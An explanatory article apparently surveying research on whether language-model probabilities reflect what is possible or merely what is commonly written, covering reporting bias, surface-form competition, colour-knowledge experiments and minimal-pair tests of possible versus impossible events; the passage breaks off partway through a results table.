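# Do a language model's probabilities track what is possible or what is commonly written?

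## What does a language model assign probabilities to?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it calculates how likely each possible next word is. By repeating that step, it can calculate the probability of an existing text or write a new one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on enormous collections of web pages, books and news. Much of that text describes the world, so researchers and users often treat the probabilities as evidence about the world. They may take a sentence's very low probability as a sign that the event it describes is unlikely or impossible. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the probabilities measure.

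### From tokens to sentences

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256. At each step the network computes a number z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

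The probability of a whole string follows from the product rule. One multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) × P(end | w₁ … wₙ)

The last factor, which *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) includes in its definition, is the probability that the string stops there. Without it, the product is only the probability that a text begins with these words. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) put a full stop after each phrase they scored, such as "washing your hair with applause". Without the full stop, that phrase could have continued with "playing on a speaker in the bathroom" and described something ordinary.

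To use invented but realistic numbers, the five words of "The teacher bought the laptop" might have probabilities 0.05, 0.001, 0.002, 0.2 and 0.001 in their contexts, and the sentence might then end with probability 0.3. The product is 6 × 10⁻¹², or six in a trillion. Ordinary sentences have probabilities this small. Researchers therefore work with log probabilities, which are added rather than multiplied, so a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Many papers flip the sign and call the result surprisal, so a high surprisal means a low probability.

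### What training aims at

Engineers first train the network on raw text, a stage called pretraining. At every position, the network produces probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure computes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the network gave the token that came next. The average of this loss is the cross-entropy. The procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process on more text. Llama 3's pretraining covered 15 trillion tokens.

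Suppose that in the training text, "The coin landed on" is followed by "heads" 70 percent of the time and "tails" 30 percent. A model that gives "heads" probability q and "tails" probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.611 at q = 0.7. The model with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the proportions in the text, even if all the coins were fair.

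Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, call this task distribution estimation and stress that the distribution being estimated is that of the data. It would match the distribution of events only if the training text contained nothing but accurate reports and reported events in proportion to how often they happen. They think training text is rarely like this, partly because of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual.

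A network at this stage is a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. Engineers first fine-tune the model on instructions paired with responses chosen to be helpful, still using a cross-entropy loss. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses for matching human preferences or, more recently, for successful reasoning. The reward alone would be highest if the model put all its probability on the single best response. In practice, engineers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretraining distribution, so the model ends up somewhere between that distribution and one concentrated on the best response.

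This makes the token probabilities of an assistant harder to interpret. Wagner and Abend show why with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The best strategy for guessing each toss is always to guess heads, which is right 60 percent of the time. Guessing heads on a random 60 percent of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "heads" towards 1, which is neither the coin's bias nor the frequency of the word in ordinary text. Wagner and Abend note that a base model can behave in the same way if the prompt asks for a prediction, because the text that follows such requests consists of people's predictions. In the rest of this section, "model" means a base model unless stated otherwise.

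### Text probability, event probability and possibility

Text probability is the probability that a model gives to a string of words, alone or after a prompt. Event probability is how likely the described event is in the world, whatever anyone writes about it. The two can differ: somebody in Paris will almost certainly blink within the next minute, but hardly anyone will write it down, while novels often describe dragons, which do not exist. Possibility, as usually understood, has no degrees, because an event either is compatible with the laws of nature (or some other chosen constraint) or it isn't. Event probability does not settle whether an event is possible, since an ideally sharp dart has probability zero of hitting any particular point on the board, and yet it hits one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Surface Form Competition* and add that language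 models "only model what people are likely to write".

The softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context, because the exponential of any number is positive. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Even "chilling a drink with yesterday" and a page of random punctuation have probabilities above zero, so a probability above zero can't be used to identify what is possible.

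Training also discourages probabilities near zero. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out that the loss for an observed token goes to infinity as its probability approaches zero. Since no network can identify exactly which continuations never occur, it has to place a little probability on every token. They describe the model's distribution as a mixture, λ × (the true distribution of text) + (1 − λ) × (something close to uniform over the vocabulary).

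When a model writes text, most sampling methods set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero before drawing one, but these zeros have little to do with impossibility. For example, when a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word. A common method called top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens that covers, say, 95 percent of the probability. Here that set contains only "Trump", so, as Hewitt and colleagues observe, the method rules out every other person named Donald.

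A small positive threshold t also fails to separate sentences about possible events from sentences about impossible ones. The probabilities of all complete strings add up to at most one, so at most 1/t of them can have a probability above t. If the threshold is one in a trillion, at most a trillion sentences can exceed it. But infinitely many sentences describe possible events, since one can always add another harmless clause. Any threshold therefore excludes infinitely many of them. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) makes essentially this argument about grammar. Once a single ungrammatical string has positive probability, infinitely many grammatical strings must have a lower one. The same argument applies to possibility without change.

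Averaging the log probability over the tokens, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman do for their short phrases, removes much of the effect of length, but it makes the score depend on how the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides the words. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared scoring methods on fifty small models, covering ten languages with five vocabulary sizes each. The average loss per token fell as the tokenizer produced more tokens (rank correlation −0.93), while the summed sentence score had no significant relation to the token count. Neither averaging nor summing corrects for rare words. In an example from Hu and colleagues, "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store", though both describe the same kind of errand.

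A low probability also has too many possible causes. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) altered the endings of fifty ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". One version was ungrammatical ("water cold"), another was odd but still named something a person could drink ("cold tears"), and a third made no sense as something to drink ("cold laptops"). In all eight models tested, endings like "cold laptops" raised surprisal, which increases as probability falls, more than the scrambled word order did. In seven of the eight, surprisal did not differ significantly between the "cold tears" sentences and the ungrammatical ones. The scores of the different groups overlapped heavily. The paper argues against using probabilities as a test of grammar, but the overlap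 makes it just as hard to infer from a single score that something is impossible.

### The message and its wording

Hu and colleagues offer a useful way to think about where a score comes from. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, occasionally with a mistake. The probability of a string s is then a sum over all messages m and over whether the writer follows the grammar (g = 1) or slips (g = 0):

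P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The term P(m) is the probability that somebody sets out to express the message m. In a toy example, GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People mostly write about one moon, so messages about several are rare, and this rarity lowers the probability more than the grammatical error does. The fact that Earth has one moon therefore affects the sentence's probability through what people choose to write about.

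To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues count the choice of wording as part of the message. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express two messages in their sense. For comparing descriptions of the same event it helps to go one step beyond their formula and split the message into a meaning and a wording. Leaving errors and ambiguity aside, that gives

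P(s) = P(meaning) × P(wording | meaning)

The following numbers are again invented, and the first row matches the earlier calculation.

| Sentence | P(meaning) | P(wording given meaning) | Text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| The laptop was bought by the teacher. | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.002 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| The teacher bought the harp. | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

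The two laptop sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, yet their text probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred because of wording alone. The harp sentence scores ten times higher than the passive laptop sentence, although people express its meaning a tenth as often. Ranking the events by these scores would therefore put laptops and harps in the right order only if the laptop sentence were active. Even the meaning column measures how often people express something, not how often it happens.

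Researchers get around part of this with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect. For a grammatical sentence s and a version s′ with a single error, Hu and colleagues derive

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where ε is the small chance of an error and A is roughly constant across pairs. Subtract one line from the other and the message drops out, which leaves the cost of the error. They tested the framework on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The two members of a pair rose and fell together in log probability, as the equations imply, and the link was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were further apart. Without the pairing the picture was much worse. When they pooled the English sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by score, no scoring method got above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is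 perfect separation. On the paired comparisons the same models were right about 80 percent of the time.

To study how a model scores events, researchers vary the meaning of a sentence while keeping its wording as similar as possible. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words in the same construction, so a difference between their scores plausibly reflects the meaning.

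Having many wordings for one answer also causes a problem when a model has to choose from a list. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface-form competition, because different strings for the same thing compete for a fixed amount of probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but "puddle" can get a higher probability because much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranks "Canada" higher if the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

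*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the size of the effect as the total probability of each listed answer's synonyms, excluding the listed string itself, summed over all the listed answers. The effect cannot change which answer ranks first if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. For example, if those answers have probabilities 0.60 and 0.30, all other strings together have 0.10, which is too little to close the gap of 0.30. If they have 0.15 and 0.05, the remaining 0.80 could include enough synonyms of the second answer to put it first.

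Holtzman and colleagues correct for wording by dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is", so that a rare expression is not penalized for being rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 57.6 to 53.5 percent on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a passage. Another approach adds up the probabilities of all strings that mean the same. Somebody has to decide which strings those are, and Wagner and Abend ask how to group a string like "probably heads".

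### Kinds of possibility

Most experiments in this field sort event descriptions into four modal categories. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a probable event as one that is possible and commonplace, and an improbable event as one that is possible but not commonplace. An impossible event violates a law of nature, though it might happen in a world with different laws. An inconceivable event rests on a conceptual error, so it makes no sense to ask whether it could happen in any world. The examples below come from Hu, Sosa and Ullman, who also asked 149 people to sort such phrases. The bottom row gives the share of people's answers, across all seventy items, that matched the researchers' categories.

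| | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chilling a drink using | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
| baking a cake inside | an oven | an airfryer | a freezer | a sigh |
| smashing a pumpkin using | a hammer | a boulder | a leaf | a number |
| Agreement | 96% | 55% | 63% | 83% |

Disagreements were mainly between neighbouring categories. People called 36 percent of the improbable phrases probable, and 24 percent of the impossible ones nonsense (the experiment's word for "inconceivable"). Some of this disagreement arose because the examples can be interpreted in ways that make them possible. A propane refrigerator does chill drinks with a flame, and "the number five" could be the name of a particular hair dryer. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call such interpretations coercions.

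A second group of fifty people rated how likely each event was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, with no statistical difference between the two sets of ratings. Yet people distinguish the two categories quite reliably. So the categories do not seem to be captured by thresholds, such as one in a hundred for "improbable", one in a million for "impossible" and one in a trillion for "inconceivable", even when the probabilities are people's own estimates for events rather than probabilities of text. Hu, Sosa and Ullman say that this refutes only the simplest version of the threshold idea. A slider may also be too coarse to show differences so close to zero.

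Philosophers draw a related distinction between three kinds of possibility. An event is physically possible if it fits the laws of nature, conceptually possible if it fits the meanings of the concepts involved, and logically possible if its description contains no formal contradiction. Each kind is wider than the one before. Levitating a feather by thought alone is physically impossible but makes sense as a story. A married bachelor is conceptually impossible, though the contradiction appears only once one defines "bachelor". A drink that is cold and not cold, in the same sense and at the same time, is logically impossible. The "impossible" category in the table covers physical impossibility, and the "inconceivable" category covers one kind of conceptual impossibility, in which a verb is combined with the wrong type of thing. Married bachelors and outright contradictions belong to neither,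 so results on the four categories do not automatically apply to them.

Papers use these labels differently, which can mislead readers. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, classify "The laptop bought the teacher" as impossible. Lepori and colleagues use the same sentence as an example of the inconceivable, because buying requires an animate buyer, and their overview of data sets lists Kauf and colleagues' material as having no impossible sentences. Much of Kauf and colleagues' evidence about possible and impossible events therefore concerns what Lepori and colleagues call inconceivable events. That evidence does not show that a model separates a cake in an oven from a cake in a freezer. Kauf and colleagues also say that such events are impossible "in the absence of contextual information", a sensible caution because a children's book could describe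 a laptop that buys things.

### The dispute

In the best-known denial that language models can handle any of this, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that such programs "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay for the *New York Times*. The next sentence is about languages: humans can learn only languages of a certain kind, while the programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) notes that the essay linked these words to a 2020 paper by Mitchell and Bowers, which trained neural networks on unnatural languages. People often quote the line about the possible and the impossible as a claim about the world. Leivada and colleagues take it first as a claim about languages, though they consider other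 senses.

On that reading, the evidence is mixed. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, cite several experiments in which models learned real languages more efficiently than artificial, impossible variants, and one with a less clear result. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested more languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones, and the impossible variant was often easier to learn. This disagreement doesn't settle whether a model's probabilities track which events can happen, because a system could learn any grammar and still track that.

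Chomsky and colleagues write in their essay that intelligence requires the ability to say "what could and could not be the case". Someone who lets go of an apple can predict that it will fall. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They argue that machine learning is limited to description and prediction.

The opposing argument is that good prediction already requires some of this knowledge. Kauf and colleagues borrow the example "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy …" from psychology. A reader who knows about washing and shampoo expects "hair" much more than "car". A network trained to predict the next word does better if it represents the same regularity, especially on sentences it has never seen, where memorization doesn't help. Hu, Sosa and Ullman similarly argue that because people write about events and physical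 observations, a model may learn the properties of the world that make some sentences more likely than others.

How far this goes is an empirical question, and the training objective limits what we can assume. Training on prediction rewards a network for learning a constraint on the world only where that constraint shows up in text. Leivada and colleagues grant that models register the impossible if "impossible" means a pattern that never occurs in the training data. But a sentence may be missing from the data because what it describes cannot happen, or because it is too ordinary for anyone to mention, and the cross-entropy loss treats both absences alike. If a model still gives the two sentences different probabilities, the difference must come from what it has generalised from other text.

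## How does the frequency of a description relate to the frequency of the event?

Before neural networks became the standard method, researchers who wanted to give computers general knowledge collected statements from large bodies of text and trusted the most frequent ones. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared such counts with facts that everybody knows and reported evidence of reporting bias, a mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. Its main source was a set of phrase counts that Google had drawn from about a trillion words of web text around 2006. In that set, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases like "my eyes" outnumber phrases like "my spleen" by almost 400 to one, although nearly everybody has both.

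For most such comparisons, nobody has a count of the events themselves. Crashes are an exception, so the last column below gives the number of mentions per crash.

| | Crashes (US, 2006) | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough measure of coverage, because the crash data cover a single year in the United States, while the web pages also cover other countries and years. But the column's values for motorcycles and planes differ by a factor of about 2,700, far more than this mismatch could plausibly explain. Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

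### Why writers leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme attribute much of the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which a speaker should be as informative as the situation requires, and no more. A cooperative speaker therefore leaves out what the hearer can work out from the general knowledge they share. For example, someone who says "I paid for the book" wouldn't normally add "and then I owned it".

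Surprisal can quantify this when applied to a hearer instead of a model, using base-2 logarithms to give a value in bits. To someone who is 95 percent sure that a banana is yellow, the word "yellow" conveys 0.07 bits and the word "green" 4.3 bits. "Green" conveys almost sixty times as much information for about the same effort.

Rare things don't always get written about, though. A scratch on the left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone writes about it, because it doesn't matter. People also report what they value, even when it is ordinary. "Won the race" occurs six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Red hair gets more than its share of mentions, but "brown hair" is still more common in the web counts, by 595,000 to 383,000. We therefore can't correct the bias by assuming that whatever is rare in text is common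 in the world.

People hardly ever write down the most basic facts. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include that solid objects persist over time and that people can't walk through walls. This matters for experiments on impossible events, such as those in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which found that models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

### News, fiction and copies

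Other habits also distort the record. Newspapers choose events that interest their readers, and the choice differs from paper to paper and page to page. The sports section, for example, over-reports matches. Historical records over-represent famous people. Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense for computers, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone from that period in its database was.

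Fiction and figures of speech describe things that never happened. Gordon and Van Durme examined statements that a program called Knext had extracted from novels, newspapers, blogs and Wikipedia. It had extracted 327 times that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. It had also extracted that pigs may fly, from the idiom, and that lies may be true, from repeated mentions of the film *True Lies*. Repetition raises the counts of song lyrics too, because many websites copy them word for word. Each copy of a sentence is counted, even though it adds no evidence to the original.

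### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of bananas are yellow and 5 percent are green. Writers mention the colour of 1 percent of the yellow ones and 30 percent of the green ones. Of 10,000 bananas that people write about, 9,500 are yellow, and writers mention the colour of 95 of them. The other 500 are green, and writers mention the colour of 150. Green bananas therefore account for 150 of the 245 colour mentions, or about 61 percent.

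In general, the odds in the text are the odds in the world multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rates:

(green mentions / yellow mentions) = (green bananas / yellow bananas) × (reporting rate for green / reporting rate for yellow)

In this example, the odds are (5/95) × (30/1) ≈ 1.58, which again corresponds to a probability of 61 percent. A model minimises its loss on such text by giving "green" a probability of 0.61 wherever a writer is about to name a banana's colour. Ten times as much text from the same writers would not change that figure.

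Green would also make up 61 percent of the colour mentions if 61 percent of bananas were green and writers mentioned both colours at the same rate. Estimating the share of green bananas from the mentions therefore requires the ratio of the reporting rates, which the colour counts alone don't provide. A reader who knows that writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is green can also draw an inference when no colour is stated. Of the 9,755 bananas whose colour nobody mentions, 9,405 are yellow, so a banana of unstated colour has a 96 percent probability of being yellow.

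Real counts show the same pattern. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" appears 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

### What the early models inherited

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the comparison of murder and breathing with GPT-2 and with BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. They took twenty things that people do or undergo, from blinking to being murdered, and estimated from published figures how often each happens in an average American lifetime. They collected the models' scores for the same verbs in sentences such as "The person is …" and compared them with the real frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.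 By this measure, all three models were further from the real frequencies than plain phrase counts from text were, with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, compared with 2.94 for the counts.

Being murdered appeared 8.5 times as often as breathing in the phrase counts. The ratio fell to 2.5 in BERT's scores and rose slightly, to 9.7, in RoBERTa's. Some of the "real" frequencies are also unreliable. The figure of 50,000 thoughts a day, for example, comes from a website called Subliminal Pro. A bigger problem is that completions of "The person is …" don't measure how often anything happens. Even a perfect model of English text would rank "breathing" low there, because few writers would continue the sentence that way. Shwartz and Choi accept that the scores are not frequencies, but they tested them because other researchers use them as a stand-in for plausibility. The result is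 discouraging for that use.

Paik and colleagues studied a question with a clearer answer, what colours common objects are. They asked crowdworkers to rate how often 521 objects appear in each of eleven colours, and sorted the objects into those with one typical colour (carrots), those with a few (apples) and those that can have almost any (shirts). In the digitised books, a colour word accompanied 5.6 percent of the mentions of single-colour objects and 20.3 percent of the mentions of any-colour objects, which is consistent with Grice's maxim. They then tested fourteen text-only models with prompts such as "Most bananas are …". For single-colour objects, the models' colour rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings and 0.63 with the book counts. The best model picked the right colour for 43 percent of these objects, while choosing each object's most frequent colour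 in the books was right for 44 percent. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone naturally limits a model's understanding of language.

### Larger models

Those models were small even for their time, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022), which also covered shape, material and size, found that making models bigger did not help, though its models were small too. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) gave the colour test to models of up to 540 billion parameters and got a different result. The researchers used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color …", changing the object each time, and compared the probabilities of the eleven colour words. In a second version, they put five solved examples before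 the question. The table gives the share of single-colour objects for which the typical colour got the highest probability. The GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates.

| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | – | 44% | – |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71% | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 35% | 53% |
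| PaLM | 62 billion | 44% | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53% | 81% |

Many of the remaining errors were arguable. Liu and colleagues looked at ten and found only one clear mistake, in which PaLM gave red as the color of picnic baskets.

The correlations show a similar pattern when the prompt includes the five examples. Over all 521 objects, GPT-3's correlation with the human ratings rose steadily with model size, from 0.25 to 0.62, while its correlation with the book counts rose to 0.57 and then slipped to 0.56. Without examples, even the largest PaLM stayed closer to the books (0.66) than to people (0.46). Five examples can't teach a model the colours of two hundred other objects, so it must already have had most of the information. The examples probably made the prompt look more like a list of facts, where "yellow" is the likely word.

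Liu and colleagues mention two explanations that would give the models less credit. The larger models may have memorised longer passages in which the typical colour does appear. The training text also differed from the digitised books, but they don't think this difference could be large enough to explain scores around 80 percent.

These results are old by the standards of current systems, and nobody seems to have rerun the colour test on later text-only models. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found a related weakness when it tested whether models can judge if one sentence follows from another. The models tended to be right when word frequencies pointed to the correct answer, and were more likely to make errors when that cue was weak or misleading. Fine-tuning on this kind of task made the models rely more on word frequency.

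### Ways back to the facts

The simplest remedy for this bias is already in the training text, because dictionaries, encyclopedias and children's books state what adults leave unsaid, often with words like "most" or "usually". Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how such words change what follows. A model can then give "green" a high probability for a banana in the middle of a story and "yellow" a high probability after "most bananas are", and match its training text in both places. On this account, the bias occurs in particular contexts, and a good enough model reproduces it only in those contexts.

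Text implies many ordinary facts that it rarely states. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees normally have some. Gordon and Schubert (2012) used simple patterns like these to estimate how often everyday events happen. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. Shwartz and Choi tested the idea on GPT-2 and similar models, which had to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. They added sentences about disappointed expectations, such as "she crashed her car but wasn't hurt". This usually made the results worse. The largest GPT-2's accuracy fell from 61 to 60 percent, compared with 55 percent for always giving the more common answer. The models handled negation poorly, so they rated a sentence about an onion that did *not* make the cook's eyes water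 as plausible just because onions are associated with watering eyes. Later models may well do better with the same evidence.

Images supply some of what text omits. Zhang and colleagues compared how well an object's usual colour can be found from labels that people had attached to photographs and from sentences in Wikipedia. For single-colour objects, the photograph labels agreed with the human ratings 80 percent of the time and Wikipedia 36 percent. Wikipedia's most frequent colour for penguins is blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin. Paik and colleagues found that models also benefit from images. They trained a small classifier to predict colours from the internal representations of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions. On objects the classifier had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ratings, compared with 0.55 for the best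 text-only model.

But people also leave things out when they write captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1 percent of two billion web captions describe where one thing is relative to another. Negations ("a dog without a collar") and relations in time ("before the game") were about as rare. They then tested 32 versions of an open copy of CLIP that differed in model size and amount of training. More training did not improve results on spatial relations or before-and-after questions, and it improved them very little on negation. Even the largest model chose the right caption for negation only 13 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

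This is consistent with the colour results. Kamath and colleagues leave colour out of their study because colours combine easily with objects. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model can learn the colour and the object separately and combine them even if it has rarely seen the pair. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look very different. Scale may therefore help much more when a missing fact follows from facts that people do report than when it doesn't.

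The commercial models in the same study complicate the claim that scale can't overcome the problem. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, got 98 percent on spatial relations, 97 on time and 65 on negation. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether size, better data or later training made the difference. Kamath and colleagues favour better data as the explanation, and they support this with an experiment. Given ordinary instructions, people who captioned a hundred photographs used negation in 2 captions and a relation in time in 2. When the instructions asked for these, the numbers rose to 52 and 44, so people had been able to express such facts but had seen no reason to.

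Post-training could work the same way, since engineers can choose examples that state the obvious and reward correct answers about ordinary things. It can also reintroduce the influence of word frequency. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. When the prompt asked for the best thing, all ten gave higher scores to more frequent words, partly because positive words are more common in English. After adjusting for this, the effect remained in only two models, but it remained in eight when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

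### Can contrasts between contexts reveal causes?

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, makes the more ambitious argument that models learn the structure of the world by comparing contexts. The argument starts from the method of difference. To find out which switch controls a lamp, one flips a single switch, leaves the others alone and watches the lamp. Pietsch argues that training on varied text amounts to the same procedure, with the words so far as the switches and the next word as the lamp. Suppose the training data contain "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" along with versions that replace "dog" with "cat", "German" with "French" or "word" with "token". A network has a lower loss if it learns that the first two changes affect the last word and the third does not.

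Pietsch adds that because training pushes a model's probabilities towards the relative frequencies in its data, a well-trained model's probabilities also reflect how those frequencies change across contexts. To explain why training should screen out accidental patterns, he gives the example of a street that is wet whenever it rains. Raincoats accompany wet streets in 95 percent of cases, but a model that relied on raincoats to predict a wet street would make errors that a model relying on rain would avoid, so training should lead it to ignore raincoats.

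That works if the text mentions the rain. If a passage mentions raincoats but not the weather, a model gets the lowest loss by using the raincoats, since they are the best clue available. Such passages should be common, because a writer who has mentioned raincoats has little need to add that it was raining.

Pietsch limits the claim that a contrast in text matches a contrast in the world to training corpora that are "adequately chosen". The banana formula illustrates what this involves if we compare bananas in a shop with bananas on the tree, and assume that 90 percent of those on the tree are green.

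| | Green in the world | Colour mentioned if green | Colour mentioned if yellow | Green among colour mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 5% | 30% | 1% | 61% |
| Tree, same reporting habits | 90% | 30% | 1% | 99.6% |
| Tree, reversed habits | 90% | 1% | 30% | 23% |

If writers have the same reporting habits for the tree and the shop, both percentages in the text are wrong, but the odds of green are still 171 times higher on the tree than in the shop, just as they are in the world. This is because the ratio of reporting rates cancels out. The result counts in Pietsch's favour, since it means a model can learn what makes a difference even from badly biased frequencies.

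The last row is closer to what Grice's maxim predicts. Green is the expected colour for bananas on a tree, so writers mention the yellow ones. Green makes up 23 percent of the colour mentions for trees and 61 percent for shops, so a model that learned this contrast perfectly would get the effect of picking and ripening backwards. The method of difference requires that nothing else relevant changes between the compared cases, a condition Pietsch calls homogeneity. This comparison doesn't meet that condition, because both the bananas and the writers' habits change between shop and tree.

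Removing duplicates, which Pietsch cites as a sign that variety matters more than repetition, doesn't solve this, because many writers can follow the same habit in different sentences. Text by people who record a result whether or not it surprises them would help. Weather logs and laboratory notebooks come close, because the people who keep them write down ordinary readings too.

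## Do models give possible events higher probability than impossible ones?

A model can misjudge how common green bananas are and still give them a higher probability than singing bananas. Researchers therefore often ignore the size of the probabilities and check only their order. They use minimal pairs, which they make by taking a sentence about a possible event and changing one thing so that the event becomes impossible or unlikely. The model gets a pair right if it gives the more plausible event the higher probability. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50 percent.

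One way to make a pair is to swap the roles, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so a rare word can't decide the comparison. But the words appear in different contexts, and the difference between the two scores is

log [P(teacher | The) / P(laptop | The)] + log [P(bought | The teacher) / P(bought | The laptop)] + …

with one more term for each later word. The first term has nothing to do with buying. If English sentences begin with teachers more often than with laptops, it favours the correct sentence before the verb has even appeared. Passive versions provide a check, because the correct sentence is then "The laptop was bought by the teacher", which begins with the laptop.

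The other way is to replace a single word. "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is odd but possible, but the same sentence ending in "by the brake" is impossible. The words before the last one are identical, so their probabilities cancel. Apart from the full stop, the comparison is between P(explorer | context) and P(brake | context). However, the two words may also differ in how common they are and in how strongly people associate them with cars.

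### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf and colleagues used both kinds of pair in their 2023 study, with 1,215 pairs in total, counting active and passive versions separately. They adapted the sentences from earlier experiments in psychology and neuroscience and scored them with five base models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT. MPT was the largest, with 30 billion parameters. For comparison, they used people's ratings of how plausible or typical each event was, on a scale from 1 to 7. People counted as correct on a pair if they gave the more plausible event a higher average rating.

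| Example of a pair | Change | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | Possible to impossible | 93–98% | 100% |
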